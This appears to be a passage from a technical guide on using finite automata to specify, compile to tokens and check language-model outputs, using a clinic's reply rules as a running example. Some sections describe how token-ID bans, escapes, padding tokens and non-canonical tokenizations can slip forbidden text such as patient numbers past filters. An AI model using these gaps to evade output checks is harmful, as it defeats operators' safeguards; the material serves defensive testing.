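In most regex libraries, the dot matches any character except a line break, so `.*` isn't the same as `Σ*`. A first-line pattern that ends in `.*` rejects advice that runs to two paragraphs.

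These expressions also settle some of the open questions. A reply of "OK" alone passes, but "OK." fails. A reply containing "PT-" followed by seven digits fails because it also contains "PT-" followed by six.

### The clinic's automaton

The first-line rule has nine states. Any character that the table doesn't mention leads to "broken".

| State | Transitions | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| empty (start) | O leads to O, R leads to R | no |
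| O | K leads to word | no |
| R | E leads to RE | no |
| RE | F leads to REF | no |
| REF | E leads to REFE | no |
| REFE | R leads to word | no |
| word | a line break leads to rest | yes |
| rest | every character leads to rest | yes |
| broken | every character leads to broken | no |

The ten states for "contains a patient number" can be numbered 0 to 9 by how many characters of the pattern the text currently ends with. In states 0 to 8, the expected character raises the number by one, an unexpected P sets it to 1, and any other character sets it to 0. State 9 is accepting, and the automaton never leaves it. To get the complement, software swaps accepting and rejecting states, so states 0 to 8 accept and state 9 becomes a rejecting trap state.

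The swap is correct only for a deterministic automaton with a transition for every symbol. In a nondeterministic automaton, a string can have one path that ends in an accepting state and another that ends in a rejecting state. After the swap, the automaton would still accept that string.

With the 282 states of the length rule, the intersection could have up to 25,380 states, but software doesn't need to build them all. It starts from the triple of start states and adds only the triples that some text can reach. If one part of a triple is broken, the reply has failed regardless of the others, so all such triples can share one trap state.

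While the reply is still on its first line, it must be empty or one of O, R, OK, RE, REF, REFE and REFER, which gives eight triples. OK and REFER share a state in the first-line automaton, but they count as separate triples because their lengths differ.

The shortest text that gets past the first line is "OK" and a line break, which is three characters. At that point no part of a patient number can have appeared, so there is one triple. One character later the reply may contain a P, so there are two triples. The number of triples rises by one with each character until it reaches nine, at a length of 11, and stays there.

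| Part of the reply | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| On the first line | 8 |
| Past the first line, 3 to 10 characters so far | 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 |
| Past the first line, 11 to 280 characters so far | 270 × 9 = 2,430 |
| Broken | 1 |
| **Total** | **2,475** |

Without the shared trap, the total would be 5,527.

Minimisation removes another 36 states. At 280 characters the text can't continue, so the nine states that track how much of a patient number it ends with merge into one. At 279 characters only state 8 can still lead to a complete number, so the nine states merge into two. The saving falls by one with each character further from the limit, from eight states at 280 characters to one at 273, and 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36. This leaves 2,439 states in the smallest DFA for the clinic's specification. With 11 groups of characters, its transition table has 26,829 entries.

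The length rule accounts for nearly all of this. The other two rules together need only 17 states: seven on the first line, nine after it and one trap. A program could judge a finished reply by running that small automaton and counting the characters separately.

Keeping rules separate is riskier during generation. In the earlier example of a 20-character reply that must contain WARNING, the reply can become impossible to complete while each rule could still be satisfied on its own. Checking the rules' intersection reveals this immediately. The clinic's rules never conflict this way, because their only obligation must be met on the first line.

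### State explosion

The clinic's 2,475 states are easy to handle, but a simple-looking rule can need far more. Like the earlier rule about the twentieth character from the end, "the tenth character from the end is x" needs far fewer states in a nondeterministic automaton (11) than in a deterministic one (1,024). The nondeterministic automaton's start state loops on every character. At each x, the automaton can also start a branch, treating that x as the tenth character from the end. The branch reads nine more characters and accepts if the text stops there.

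Software converts this to a DFA by the subset construction, in which each DFA state is a set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in. Here the set records which of the last ten characters were x, so there are 2¹⁰ sets.

Prohibitions can require a very large number of states for the same reason. If a rule forbids a y exactly ten characters after an x, a checker has to track the position of every x among the last ten characters, which takes 1,025 states including the trap. If the rule forbids a y anywhere within ten characters after an x, only the most recent x matters, and 12 states are enough. The writer often means the second rule.

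If the exact rule is necessary, there are two ways to avoid the explosion in states. A checker for finished outputs can read from right to left, so that the rule about the tenth character from the end needs only 12 states. Alternatively, a program can keep the nondeterministic automaton and track the set of possible states as it reads, which here takes 11 bits of memory. Complement and inclusion are harder to compute for a nondeterministic automaton because the usual algorithms determinise it first.

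Removing strings from a language can also enlarge its automaton. Kuchnik and colleagues report that filtering words out of a query can make the automaton much larger, so their system can postpone the filter until it runs the query.

### Long lists of answers

Some specifications are long lists. If the clinic wanted a diagnosis code instead of OK or REFER, the reply would have to be one of the 74,719 codes in the 2026 release of ICD-10-CM, the American diagnosis catalogue. General-purpose tools treat such a list as one very large regular expression.

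*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* builds a trie instead, a tree in which answers share a path for as long as they begin alike. Before decoding starts, the program works out which of the model's tokens can follow at each point in the tree. The paper compares its preparation times with those of XGrammar and LLGuidance, two general tools for constrained decoding, on invented tool names and a model with about 151,000 tokens:

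| Answers in the list | Trie | XGrammar | LLGuidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 ms | 3 ms | 1 ms |
| 100 | 31 ms | 15 ms | 1 ms |
| 1,000 | 33 ms | 75 ms | 3 ms |
| 10,000 | 40 ms | 239 ms | 24 ms |

The trie's preparation time hardly grows with the number of answers because most of it goes into indexing the model's tokens. A program can do that once and reuse the index for other lists. With 100,000 answers, the trie takes 67 milliseconds and XGrammar takes 2.7 seconds. For short lists the trie is the slowest of the three, and LLGuidance prepares faster at every size in the table. The trie's advantage over LLGuidance is in looking up the permitted tokens at each step, after preparation.

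The trie guarantees a valid code, but the paper's method produced no correct answers on the complete ICD-10-CM list. The paper attributes this to the model rather than the trie.

The paper also claims that a trie is always the smallest DFA for its list, apart from a trap state. That's wrong if two answers end the same way after different beginnings. Its own example has the answers medical_billing, medical_coding and medical_records. After medical_bill and after medical_cod, the only possible continuation is "ing", so the two states are equivalent by the Myhill–Nerode test. Merging all such states reduces the trie from 29 states to 24. *Incremental construction of minimal acyclic finite-state automata* describes how to do this word by word from a sorted list, without storing the full trie. The mistake affects only the claim about size, because the trie still accepts exactly the right answers.

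### Choosing a notation

The clinic's rules happen to suit regular expressions, but other requirements are easier to write in other notations.

| Notation | Suits | What stays regular | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Programmers; layouts and short patterns | The basic operations, bounded repetition, lookahead | References to earlier text, recursion |
| An automaton drawn directly | Rules about order, with few states | Everything | Nothing |
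| Temporal logic over finite sequences | People trained in formal methods; logs of actions | Everything, though some regular languages are out of reach | Nothing |
| JSON Schema | Developers who need data fields | Flat or boundedly nested records with regular fields | Recursive schemas; unique items, if the items are arbitrary strings |
| Context-free grammars | Programming languages and nested data | Grammars with recursion only at the right-hand end of a rule | Nesting without a limit |

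Regular expression libraries can express some languages that aren't regular. A backreference, such as `\1`, matches a repeat of whatever an earlier group matched. The pattern `(.*)\1` therefore describes any string written twice in a row, and the set of such strings isn't regular. If the group can match only finitely many strings, as in `(OK|REFER).*\1`, the language is still regular. Lookahead, which tests the coming text without consuming it, also keeps the language regular if it contains no backreferences, and it's often the only way to write a complement in a library. Libraries also differ in small ways. For example, `\d` matches digits from every script by default in Python but only 0 to 9 in JavaScript.

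**Temporal logic.** Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences with operators such as G ("at every point from now on"), F ("at some point"), X ("at the next point") and U ("until"). The rule "send only after approve" becomes `(¬send U approve) ∨ G ¬send`, which means that no "send" occurs until an "approve" does, or that no "send" ever occurs. LTL over finite sequences can't express "the number of lines is even", although a DFA needs only two states to track whether the number of line breaks is odd or even.

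The original LTL describes infinite sequences, and most published tools and tests use that version. A finite log, however, has a last symbol with nothing after it. For example, `G(refer → X notify)` requires "notify" immediately after every "refer", so a log that ends with "refer" fails under the usual finite semantics. A writer who wants that log to pass needs a weaker form of "next".

**JSON Schema** describes data objects with named fields. A checker needs far more states if the fields may come in any order. With 20 required fields, it has to remember which ones have appeared, which takes at least 2²⁰ states. The keyword `pattern` searches within a value unless the writer adds anchors, so `OK|REFER` would again pass "not OK". JSON also allows any character to be written as a numeric escape, so `PT\u002d204518` becomes a patient number once a program decodes it. The ban on patient numbers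 must therefore apply to the decoded value as well as the raw text.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar describes a regular language, so a team that wants a regular specification should limit the grammar's nesting depth from the start.

### Translating rules from plain language

Many people who know what a reply should look like can't write any of these notations, so they may be tempted to ask a language model to translate their requirements. The measurements below all concern translation into LTL over infinite sequences, so they are only a rough guide to how well models write regular expressions or schemas.

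In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave each of 15 requirements from real software documents to six models five times and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2.

The researchers' difficulty ratings were a poor predictor of how often a requirement was formalised correctly. All 30 attempts were correct for a requirement rated hard, which was to retry a failed connection until one of several things happens. Only 17 per cent were correct for a rule rated medium, which allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula was "if the automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the override is permitted". When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether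 or not the override is permitted, and therefore doesn't prohibit it. The implication should run the other way, so that if the override is permitted, neither condition holds.

One rule allowed the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. Drafts of this rule were correct 27 per cent of the time, and many covered one group but omitted the other. Missing parts were the most common error in the study, with 32 cases, and 23 formulas could be true when the requirement was violated. Both kinds of error tend to make a specification too permissive, so the tests need to include examples of bad replies, since good replies won't reveal these errors.

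Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more artificial test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 1,475 formulas at random, wrote four English descriptions of each, and used software to check whether a model's translation was equivalent to the original formula. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 67 per cent. On instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48 per cent right.

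Some apparent translation errors came from mistakes in the English descriptions. The researchers reviewed the descriptions on which every model had failed and rewrote 29 per cent of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Because they reviewed only failures, the corrections were very unlikely to lower the score.

Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, and as the corresponding automata grew. The length of the English sentence had much less effect once these were taken into account. This is a good argument for having a model translate one small rule at a time rather than write the combined formula, since software can intersect the results without error.

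Well-formed output is weak evidence of a correct translation. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86 per cent of a system's formulas had correct syntax, could be satisfied and weren't trivially true, but only 28 per cent had the intended meaning. The paper's comparison models, which date from 2024, did worse. Newer models should do better on all these tests, though Newcomb and Ochoa expect some of the error patterns to persist.

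Someone who can't read formulas can still check what a formula means. Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English using fixed rules, without a language model, and ask the user to confirm the translation before anything runs. Users can check a regular expression in a similar way if they are shown some strings it accepts and some it rejects.

### Testing the specification

The emptiness test checks whether any string meets the specification. If none does, at least two of its rules conflict. For example, if the clinic adds a rule that every reply must begin with "Dear patient", the specification fails the test, and testing the rules in pairs shows that the new rule conflicts with the first-line rule. Testing whether the complement is empty is also worthwhile, because a specification that accepts every string is useless too.

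When the specification isn't empty, the same search can return the shortest reply it allows. For the clinic's specification, this is "OK", which gives no advice. If the clinic doesn't want such replies, the specification is missing an obligation.

**Inclusion.** The clinic can use an inclusion test to check its specification against a hospital-wide policy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, used this test to check formulas that language models had written from driving directions against a set of traffic rules. They judged 87 to 96 per cent of the translations accurate, depending on the model, but 98 to 100 per cent of the first drafts failed the test.

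These figures are consistent, because a faithful translation of "turn right, then go straight" leaves out the traffic rules and so allows some sequences that break them. The simplest remedy is to intersect the draft with the rules, which guarantees that every remaining sequence obeys them. If the intersection is empty, the directions contradict the rules.

Li and colleagues instead gave the counterexample to a language model, had it rewrite the formula, and repeated this until the formula passed the test. Their own system took 4.3 rounds on average, and every formula they kept complied with the rules. But rewriting can remove a requirement. In the paper's example, one clause of the final formula requires that, after the start, the car either eventually goes straight for 200 metres or never does. Every possible sequence satisfies this clause, so it no longer requires the car to go straight.

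A deletion test finds rules that have no effect. It removes one rule and checks whether the remaining specification is equivalent to the full one. If it is, the removed rule may be a harmless duplicate or a mistake.

Two people can write the same rule independently, and software can then check whether the two versions are equivalent by looking for a string that only one of them accepts. Suppose one person writes the clinic's first-line rule as `(OK|REFER)⏎Σ*` and the other writes it as `(OK|REFER)(ε|⏎Σ*)`. The shortest string that only one version accepts is "OK", which the second accepts and the first rejects, so the clinic has to decide whether a reply may stop there.

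Comparing the text of the two patterns wouldn't work, because different patterns can describe the same language. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, for example, GPT 5.2 had the highest accuracy of the six models but was the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

**Example strings.** Automata tests compare one formal description with another, so they can't detect a misunderstanding that both share. For that, the clinic needs a list of replies with the verdict that a person expects. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) does something similar for its translation benchmark, which supplies example sequences alongside each formula. The most useful examples lie close to the boundary:

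| Reply | Expected verdict | Fault that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| OK | pass | A compulsory line break |
| OK⏎Take it with food.⏎Drink water. | pass | A dot that doesn't match line breaks |
| OKAY⏎Take it with food. | fail | No boundary after the word |
| Advice:⏎OK | fail | Anchors that match at every line |
| REFER⏎See PT-20451. | pass | Too few digits in the pattern |
| REFER⏎See PPT-204518. | fail | A search that loses its place after a mismatch |
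| OK⏎ and 277 more characters | pass | A limit that is one too low |
| OK⏎ and 278 more characters | fail | A limit that is one too high |

The list should stay with the specification, and a program should rerun it after every change. Any reply that gets the wrong verdict in use should also go on the list.

A Windows-style line break (a carriage return followed by a line feed) is another good test. Without normalisation, the carriage return counts as an extra character after OK, so the first-line rule rejects the reply. This is a false alarm, an acceptable output that the specification rejects.

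### Widening a pattern by edit distance

A forbidden pattern covers only the spellings its author thought of. One way to widen it is by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Kuchnik and colleagues automate this with a step that replaces a language with all strings within one edit of a string in it. The resulting language is always regular, and applying the step twice allows two edits.

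For the patient number, the construction makes two copies of the pattern's ten positions, one for "no edit so far" and one for "one edit used". That gives 20 nondeterministic states. Ordinary matching stays within a copy. Each kind of edit leads from the first copy to the second:

- A substitution reads any character and advances one position.
- An insertion reads any character and stays at the same position.
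- A deletion advances one position without reading anything.

The second copy allows no further edits. The widened pattern doesn't always behave as one might expect:

| Text in the reply | Edits needed | Caught with one edit? |
|---|---|---|
| PT204518 | 1 | yes |
| PT 204518 | 1 | yes |
| pt-204518 | 2 | no |
| P T - 2 0 4 5 1 8 | 8 | no |
| PT-20451 | 1 | yes |
| RT-204518 | 1 | yes |

Writing the number in lower case takes two edits, but any reader would still recognise it, so the normalisation step should handle case. Putting spaces between all the characters takes eight edits, and allowing eight edits on a nine-character pattern would forbid almost everything. The last two rows may be false alarms, for example if RT- marks a radiotherapy order.

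Kuchnik and colleagues saw both effects when they searched GPT-2 XL for insults. Allowing one edit helped them find insults that an exact search missed, and the results often contained special characters and phonetic misspellings. But occasionally the edit changed the insult itself and produced a false positive.

The clinic can check for such false alarms before it uses the widened rule. It writes a pattern for each kind of identifier that replies may legitimately contain, such as RT- followed by six digits, and intersects each one with the widened pattern. If any string matches both patterns, the software returns an example, and the clinic can narrow the rule or add an exception.

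## Carrying the specification from characters to tokens

The clinic's automaton reads characters, but a language model generates tokens. To check a finished reply, a program can join the tokens into text and run the automaton on it. But to measure a model or constrain its output, the program must determine at each step which tokens would keep the reply within the specification, so it needs a token automaton, a finite automaton whose symbols are the model's tokens.

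### One text, many token sequences

Kuchnik and colleagues point out that GPT-2 can write "The" in four ways: The, Th·e, T·he and T·h·e, where a dot separates tokens. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so the text has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ token sequences. For a 280-character reply, that limit is about 10⁸⁴. The actual number is smaller because most long strings aren't tokens, but *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that it still grows exponentially with length.

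A program can count the sequences without listing them. Let N(i) be the number of ways to split the first i characters into tokens, with N(0) = 1. Each token that covers characters j + 1 to i adds N(j) to N(i). For "The", N(1) = 1, N(2) = 1 + 1 = 2 and N(3) = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses such counts to sample tokenizations of a text uniformly at random.

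A tokenizer always encodes a given text as the same one of these sequences, called the canonical tokenization. Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which splits the text into single bytes and then merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed, ordered list. Kuchnik and colleagues describe the canonical sequence as the shortest one in practice, but there are exceptions. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thinging" as T·hing·ing, although Th·inging has one token fewer (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

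The merge list binds only the tokenizer. The model chooses its tokens one at a time, so it can produce any of the sequences.

### Building the token automaton

The construction starts from the character automaton:

1. Keep its states, its start state and its accepting states.
2. For every state and every token, begin in that state and follow the token's characters one at a time.
3. Add an edge, labelled with the token, from the state where the walk began to the state where it ended.
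4. Allow the end token only in accepting states.
5. Treat a state as broken if no sequence of tokens leads from it to an accepting state.

The example below converts the clinic's first-line rule from characters to a made-up vocabulary of six tokens: O, K, OK, K⏎, REF and ER, where ⏎ is a line break. A dash marks each edge to "broken".

| State | O | K | OK | K⏎ | REF | ER | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
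| empty (start) | O | – | word | – | REF | – | no |
| O | – | word | – | rest | – | – | no |
| REF | – | – | – | – | – | word | no |
| word | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| rest | rest | rest | rest | rest | rest | rest | yes |

Both encodings of "OK" lead to the state "word". From the state O, the token K⏎ leads straight to "rest", because its K completes the word and its line break ends the first line. The states R, RE and REFE are gone because no sequence of these tokens ends in them.

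This vocabulary can't spell every reply that the rule allows. No token starts with a line break, so a model that has written REFER or the token OK has to stop. A model that has written the token O can continue with K⏎ and then give advice. Without the token ER, a model that had written REF couldn't complete an allowed reply, even though the character automaton can still get from there to REFER. The fifth step therefore looks for a path made of tokens. Real byte-level vocabularies avoid the problem by including a token for every byte.

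After any sequence of tokens, the token automaton is in the same state as the character automaton after the corresponding text. This is true at the start, and following any edge keeps it true. The token automaton therefore accepts exactly the token sequences whose text meets the specification.

Kuchnik and colleagues give the running time as O(V·k·m), where V is the number of states, k the number of tokens in the vocabulary and m the length of the longest token. The example takes at most 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 single-character steps. The clinic's full specification has 2,439 states and GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 123 million walks, one for each pair of state and token. A table that stores each destination in four bytes would take up about 490 megabytes.

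If a separate counter handles the length rule, the remaining 17 states take only about 854,000 walks. The clinic can also store the vocabulary as a trie, so tokens with the same beginning share a walk. When the walk reaches "broken", the program can rule out every token with that beginning at once.

### The same construction as a composition

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, build the same automaton differently, using a transducer, a finite automaton that also writes symbols as it reads. Their transducer reads tokens and writes characters. It has a root state and, for each token, a loop that starts and ends at the root. The edges of the loop write the token's characters one by one, and the last edge also reads the token.

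Composition feeds the characters from this transducer into the character automaton. Each state of the combined machine pairs a position inside a token with a state of the character automaton. Many of the machine's edges read no token because they write the earlier characters of a longer token. The standard algorithm for making an automaton deterministic removes those edges and leaves one edge per token, as in the direct construction.

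The construction is correct by the definition of composition. The transducer turns any token sequence x into its text, D(x), so the combined machine accepts x exactly when the character automaton accepts D(x).

The main contribution of this method is to separate the work that depends on the vocabulary from the work that depends on the specification. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so a program can build it once for each model. When the clinic changes models, it can keep the character automaton, which depends only on the specification. Composition also works with automata that have a stack, so the same method extends to many context-free grammars.

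Because every step is a standard operation, Koo and colleagues could use an existing optimised library. On five test patterns, their system compiled the constraint 6,850 to 13,400 times faster than the 2024 version of Outlines, an open-source tool. It took at most a few milliseconds, while Outlines took seconds or tens of seconds. Newer tools also prepare simple constraints in milliseconds.

Patterns that allow almost any text are still awkward because they need so many edges. After the first line, the clinic's rules permit nearly every token, so each state has nearly as many edges as the vocabulary has tokens. Koo and colleagues reduce this number by preparing lists of tokens for common cases, such as all tokens without a line break, and using a single edge for each list.

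### Tokens that cross a boundary

A person writing a specification divides the text into fields, words and punctuation, but tokens often cross the boundaries between these parts. Koo and colleagues use the pattern `(foo)(foo)*d`, written here with the basic operations, and a vocabulary of f, oo, foo, for and food. The only token that contains d is food, which also contains the last foo. If a compiler required a token to end just before the d, no output could satisfy the pattern.

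More often, such a compiler changes which output wins. In another of their examples, a model may call either foo(123) or bar(456), and each call has two tokenizations:

| Call | Score without a straddling token | Score with one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bar(456) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model scores foo(123) higher than bar(456). If the tool forbids tokens that run across the bracket, such as `r(4`, only the first column of scores remains, and bar(456) scores higher.

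A token can also extend past the end of a permitted output. If a reply must be exactly OK, a token consisting of OK and a line break is wrong, even though it starts correctly. When one permitted answer begins another, as with get and get_user in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, the state after get has to allow both the end token and a continuation. Following each token's characters to the end handles all these cases without special rules.

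### All encodings or only the canonical one

The construction above accepts every encoding of an allowed text. This suits a specification defined as a set of strings, because a reader sees the same text whichever tokens produced it. Some programs instead keep only the canonical sequences, so each text appears once, which makes outputs easier to list. These sequences also resemble the model's training data, which normally contains only canonical ones.

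The choice affects probabilities. The probability that a model writes the text s is the sum over all token sequences t that spell it:

P(s) = Σ P(t), over all t with D(t) = s

Many calculations include only the canonical token sequence, so they can underestimate a text's probability. Vieira and colleagues give an extreme case, the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter. Under GPT-2, the canonical sequence accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the text's probability, and three other encodings were more likely. Using the canonical sequence alone would underestimate the text's probability by a factor of about 37, and would make the model look safer by the same factor if the text were forbidden.

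Prohibitions also go wrong if the steps are done in the wrong order. Suppose the clinic compiles "contains a patient number" into canonical token sequences and then takes the complement over tokens. The complement includes every non-canonical encoding of a patient number, so those encodings pass. The clinic can avoid this by taking the complement over characters first and then restricting the result to canonical token sequences. If the clinic compiles to all encodings instead of only the canonical ones, the order doesn't matter.

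**Recognising canonical sequences.** For BPE, the canonical sequences form a regular language over tokens. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (2024) gives an automaton that accepts exactly these sequences, and a program can intersect it with any token automaton. In *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, Cognetta and Okazaki (2024) build transducers that enforce both a pattern and the canonical tokenization. They do this for BPE and for MaxMatch, which takes the longest matching token at each point.

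Vieira and colleagues found a simpler test by proving that a BPE sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical. An automaton therefore only has to track the last token. In the six-token example, suppose the tokenizer always encodes the text OK as one token. Then the only forbidden pair is O followed by K. The restricted automaton has seven states instead of six, counting "broken", because "rest" splits in two according to whether the last token was O.

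The proof assumes that each token in the vocabulary is canonical on its own and that the tokenizer applies BPE to the whole text. But most tokenizers first split the text into chunks with a hand-written pattern, and BPE never merges across chunks. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks after "Hi," as one token if the text ends there, but as two tokens if the word "I" follows. Whether two line-break tokens in a row are canonical therefore depends on the text that follows. A program that relies on the pair test could forbid an ordinary blank line between paragraphs. Vieira and colleagues added a list of exceptions, which means the test sometimes accepts non-canonical sequences.

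An automaton for all encodings depends only on the vocabulary, while a canonical automaton also depends on the merge list. If a new model comes with a new merge list, software can check whether the old and new lists tokenize every text the same way. *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (2026) notes that the BPE automata can produce a text that the two lists tokenize differently.

### How often models write non-canonical output

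In 2023, Kuchnik and colleagues reported that about 3 per cent of unprompted samples from GPT-2, and 2 per cent from the larger GPT-2 XL, were not canonical. Later results for whole outputs imply much higher rates.

Vieira and colleagues estimated the canonicality rate Z, the probability that a complete output is canonical. Discarding non-canonical outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest reduces a model's loss on canonical text by −log₂ Z bits. For three GPT-2 models and three Llama 3 models, the reduction was between 0.8 and 2.0 bits per text. This puts Z between about 25 and 57 per cent, so an estimated 43 to 75 per cent of unprompted outputs contained at least one non-canonical pair.

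Length could account for much of the gap between the two studies, since one unusual pair makes an output non-canonical. If such pairs occurred independently, on average once in 800 tokens, about 97 per cent of 25-token outputs would be canonical, but only 29 per cent of 1,000-token outputs. The GPT-2 outputs in the later study were up to 1,024 tokens long. The estimate is rough because the pair test makes errors.

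None of these figures describes an assistant that gives short replies to prompts. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) observes that models mostly write canonical sequences and usually give low probability to tokens that would make a sequence non-canonical. Top-k and top-p sampling should remove many of those tokens. The clinic can measure its own rate by re-encoding each reply's text and comparing the result with the tokens the model wrote. It should repeat the measurement after any fine-tuning, because *FragToken* (2026) studies fine-tuning that makes a model persistently write non-canonical sequences under ordinary prompts, which raises the cost of running it.

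Operators can also use constrained decoding to rule out non-canonical output. Vieira and colleagues prove that this never worsens a model's average fit to canonical text if the test for canonical output is exact. In their experiments, they found only small gains, at most 2.6 bits per text on losses of 161 to 369 bits, and they didn't test whether the generated text improved.

### Forbidden strings and forbidden token numbers

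Many generation libraries let a developer forbid a list of token numbers, which looks like an easy way to forbid a word. Kuchnik and colleagues warn that ambiguous tokenization makes such controls hard to use consistently. Suppose a developer wants to keep GPT-2 from writing "the", and forbids its canonical token, number 1169:

| Token numbers | Text | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1169 | the | yes |
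| 83, 258 | t·he | no |
| 400, 68 | th·e | no |
| 262 | the, with a space before it | no |

The last row is the most serious case because it is the usual form of the word mid-sentence. Forbidding token 83 (t) as well would close one gap but block every other use of that token. The ban on 1169 can also cause false alarms if a longer word has an encoding that starts with that token.

Listing every token sequence is impractical for patient numbers. There are a million nine-character numbers, each with up to 2⁸ = 256 encodings, so the list could need 256 million sequences, while the character automaton for the same rule has ten states.

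An ordinary test can miss the error. The developer runs a forbidden word through the tokenizer and confirms that the ban catches the result, but the same tokenizer produced the list of banned tokens. In real output, a reply can contain the word even though the log contains none of the banned token IDs. A better test draws random tokenizations of each forbidden example and checks that the ban stops them all. It also places each example after a space, after a bracket and inside a longer text.

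### Bytes and special tokens

Models usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each character, so a byte-level token can end partway through one. Vieira and colleagues give the example of the hugging-face emoji, which has four bytes. The first three aren't valid text on their own, and many libraries silently drop or replace such fragments. A compiler that decodes each token separately will then follow the wrong characters.

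To prevent this, Kuchnik and colleagues recommend breaking characters into bytes before matching tokens, which turns each edge of the character automaton into a chain of up to four edges. Some of the clinic's substitutions then need extra states. The en dash, the non-breaking hyphen and the zero-width space all start with the same two bytes, so only the third byte determines whether the character is read as a hyphen or ignored. The length rule must still count characters, which it can do by counting only the first byte of each, since all later bytes have values from 128 to 191.

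Vocabularies also contain special tokens, such as the end token, padding and markers that open a speaker's turn. The end token needs its own rule, as in the fourth step of the construction. The rules for the others depend on what the decoding program does with them. If the program deletes padding, a model could write PT-204, then a padding token, then 518, and the reader would see a complete patient number. The automaton must therefore stay in the same state when it reads a token that adds no text. If the program prints a marker's name, the automaton must follow the characters of that name. During generation, it is simpler to forbid all special tokens except the end token, which also prevents the model from writing invisible tokens until it reaches the cap.

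## Checking collected outputs and logs of actions

A program that runs the specification's automaton over finished replies can also check a reply while the model is still writing it. For that it needs to know, for each state, whether the verdict can still change:

- **Violated:** no accepting state is reachable, so every continuation fails.
- **Satisfied:** no rejecting state is reachable, so every continuation passes.
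- **Undecided:** both kinds of state are reachable.

A search through the transition table sorts the states once, in advance. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes REFER, a line break (⏎) and "See PT-204518.":

| Characters read | Text so far | First-line rule | Patient-number rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | REFER | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | REFER⏎ | satisfied | undecided |
| 18 | REFER⏎See PT-20451 | satisfied | undecided |
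| 19 | REFER⏎See PT-204518 | satisfied | violated |

No correct checker could report this violation sooner, because a reply that stopped after 18 characters would have been allowed. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "bad prefix" for a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. The checker reports a violation at the end of the shortest bad prefix.

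The checker can still detect a patient number too late. If the clinic shows replies as the model writes them, the reader has already seen five of the six digits. The program can prevent this by using the automaton's state number, which is how many of the latest characters could be the start of a patient number. In state 7, the program holds back the last seven characters and shows the rest.

Some rules cannot be confirmed as satisfied until the output ends. The ban on patient numbers is one, because a number could always follow. Obligations can switch between met and unmet repeatedly. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which describes a system for checking what software agents do, gives the rule that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Each new search leaves this rule unmet until a citation follows. The system checks each proposed action against the rules that can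 be broken partway through a run, and checks the others when the run is over.

A trap state records that a violation occurred, but not how many. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, avoids this limit by pairing each rule with a recovery condition. When the robot meets the condition, the automaton returns to its start state and can detect the next violation. The clinic could count leaked numbers the same way, by returning its automaton to state 0 after each match.

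### Replies cut off by a length limit

A token cap can cut off a reply before it is clear whether the reply will break a rule. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 replies with a cap of 60 tokens. Of the 940 that end on their own, 12 break a rule. The cap cuts off the other 60 replies. Three of these have already broken a rule, and the remaining 57 are undecided. All 57 have a complete first line.

| Treatment of cut-off replies | Violations | Rate |
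|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12 of 940 | 1.3% |
| Judge the text as it stands | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Count every undecided reply as a violation | 72 of 1,000 | 7.2% |

If patients will receive cut-off replies under the same cap, the clinic should judge the text as it stands, because the cap is part of the decoding setting and the text up to the cap is the whole output. If the real system will have a higher cap, the clinic can conclude only that between 1.5 and 7.2 per cent of these replies would have broken a rule. Leaving out the cut-off replies is hard to defend because it discards three known violations and removes the longest replies, which had the most room to include something forbidden.

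A reply that reaches the length cap before meeting an obligation is undecided, because it might have met the obligation if it had been allowed to continue. A test report should therefore give the number of undecided replies as well as the violation rate.

The clinic can avoid the problem by setting the cap at 1,121 tokens or more. A reply of 280 characters takes up at most 1,120 bytes in UTF-8, and an ordinary token adds at least one byte, so any reply that reaches the cap has already broken the length rule. This works only if the cap doesn't count hidden reasoning and the model can't write tokens that add no text.

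### What a sample supports

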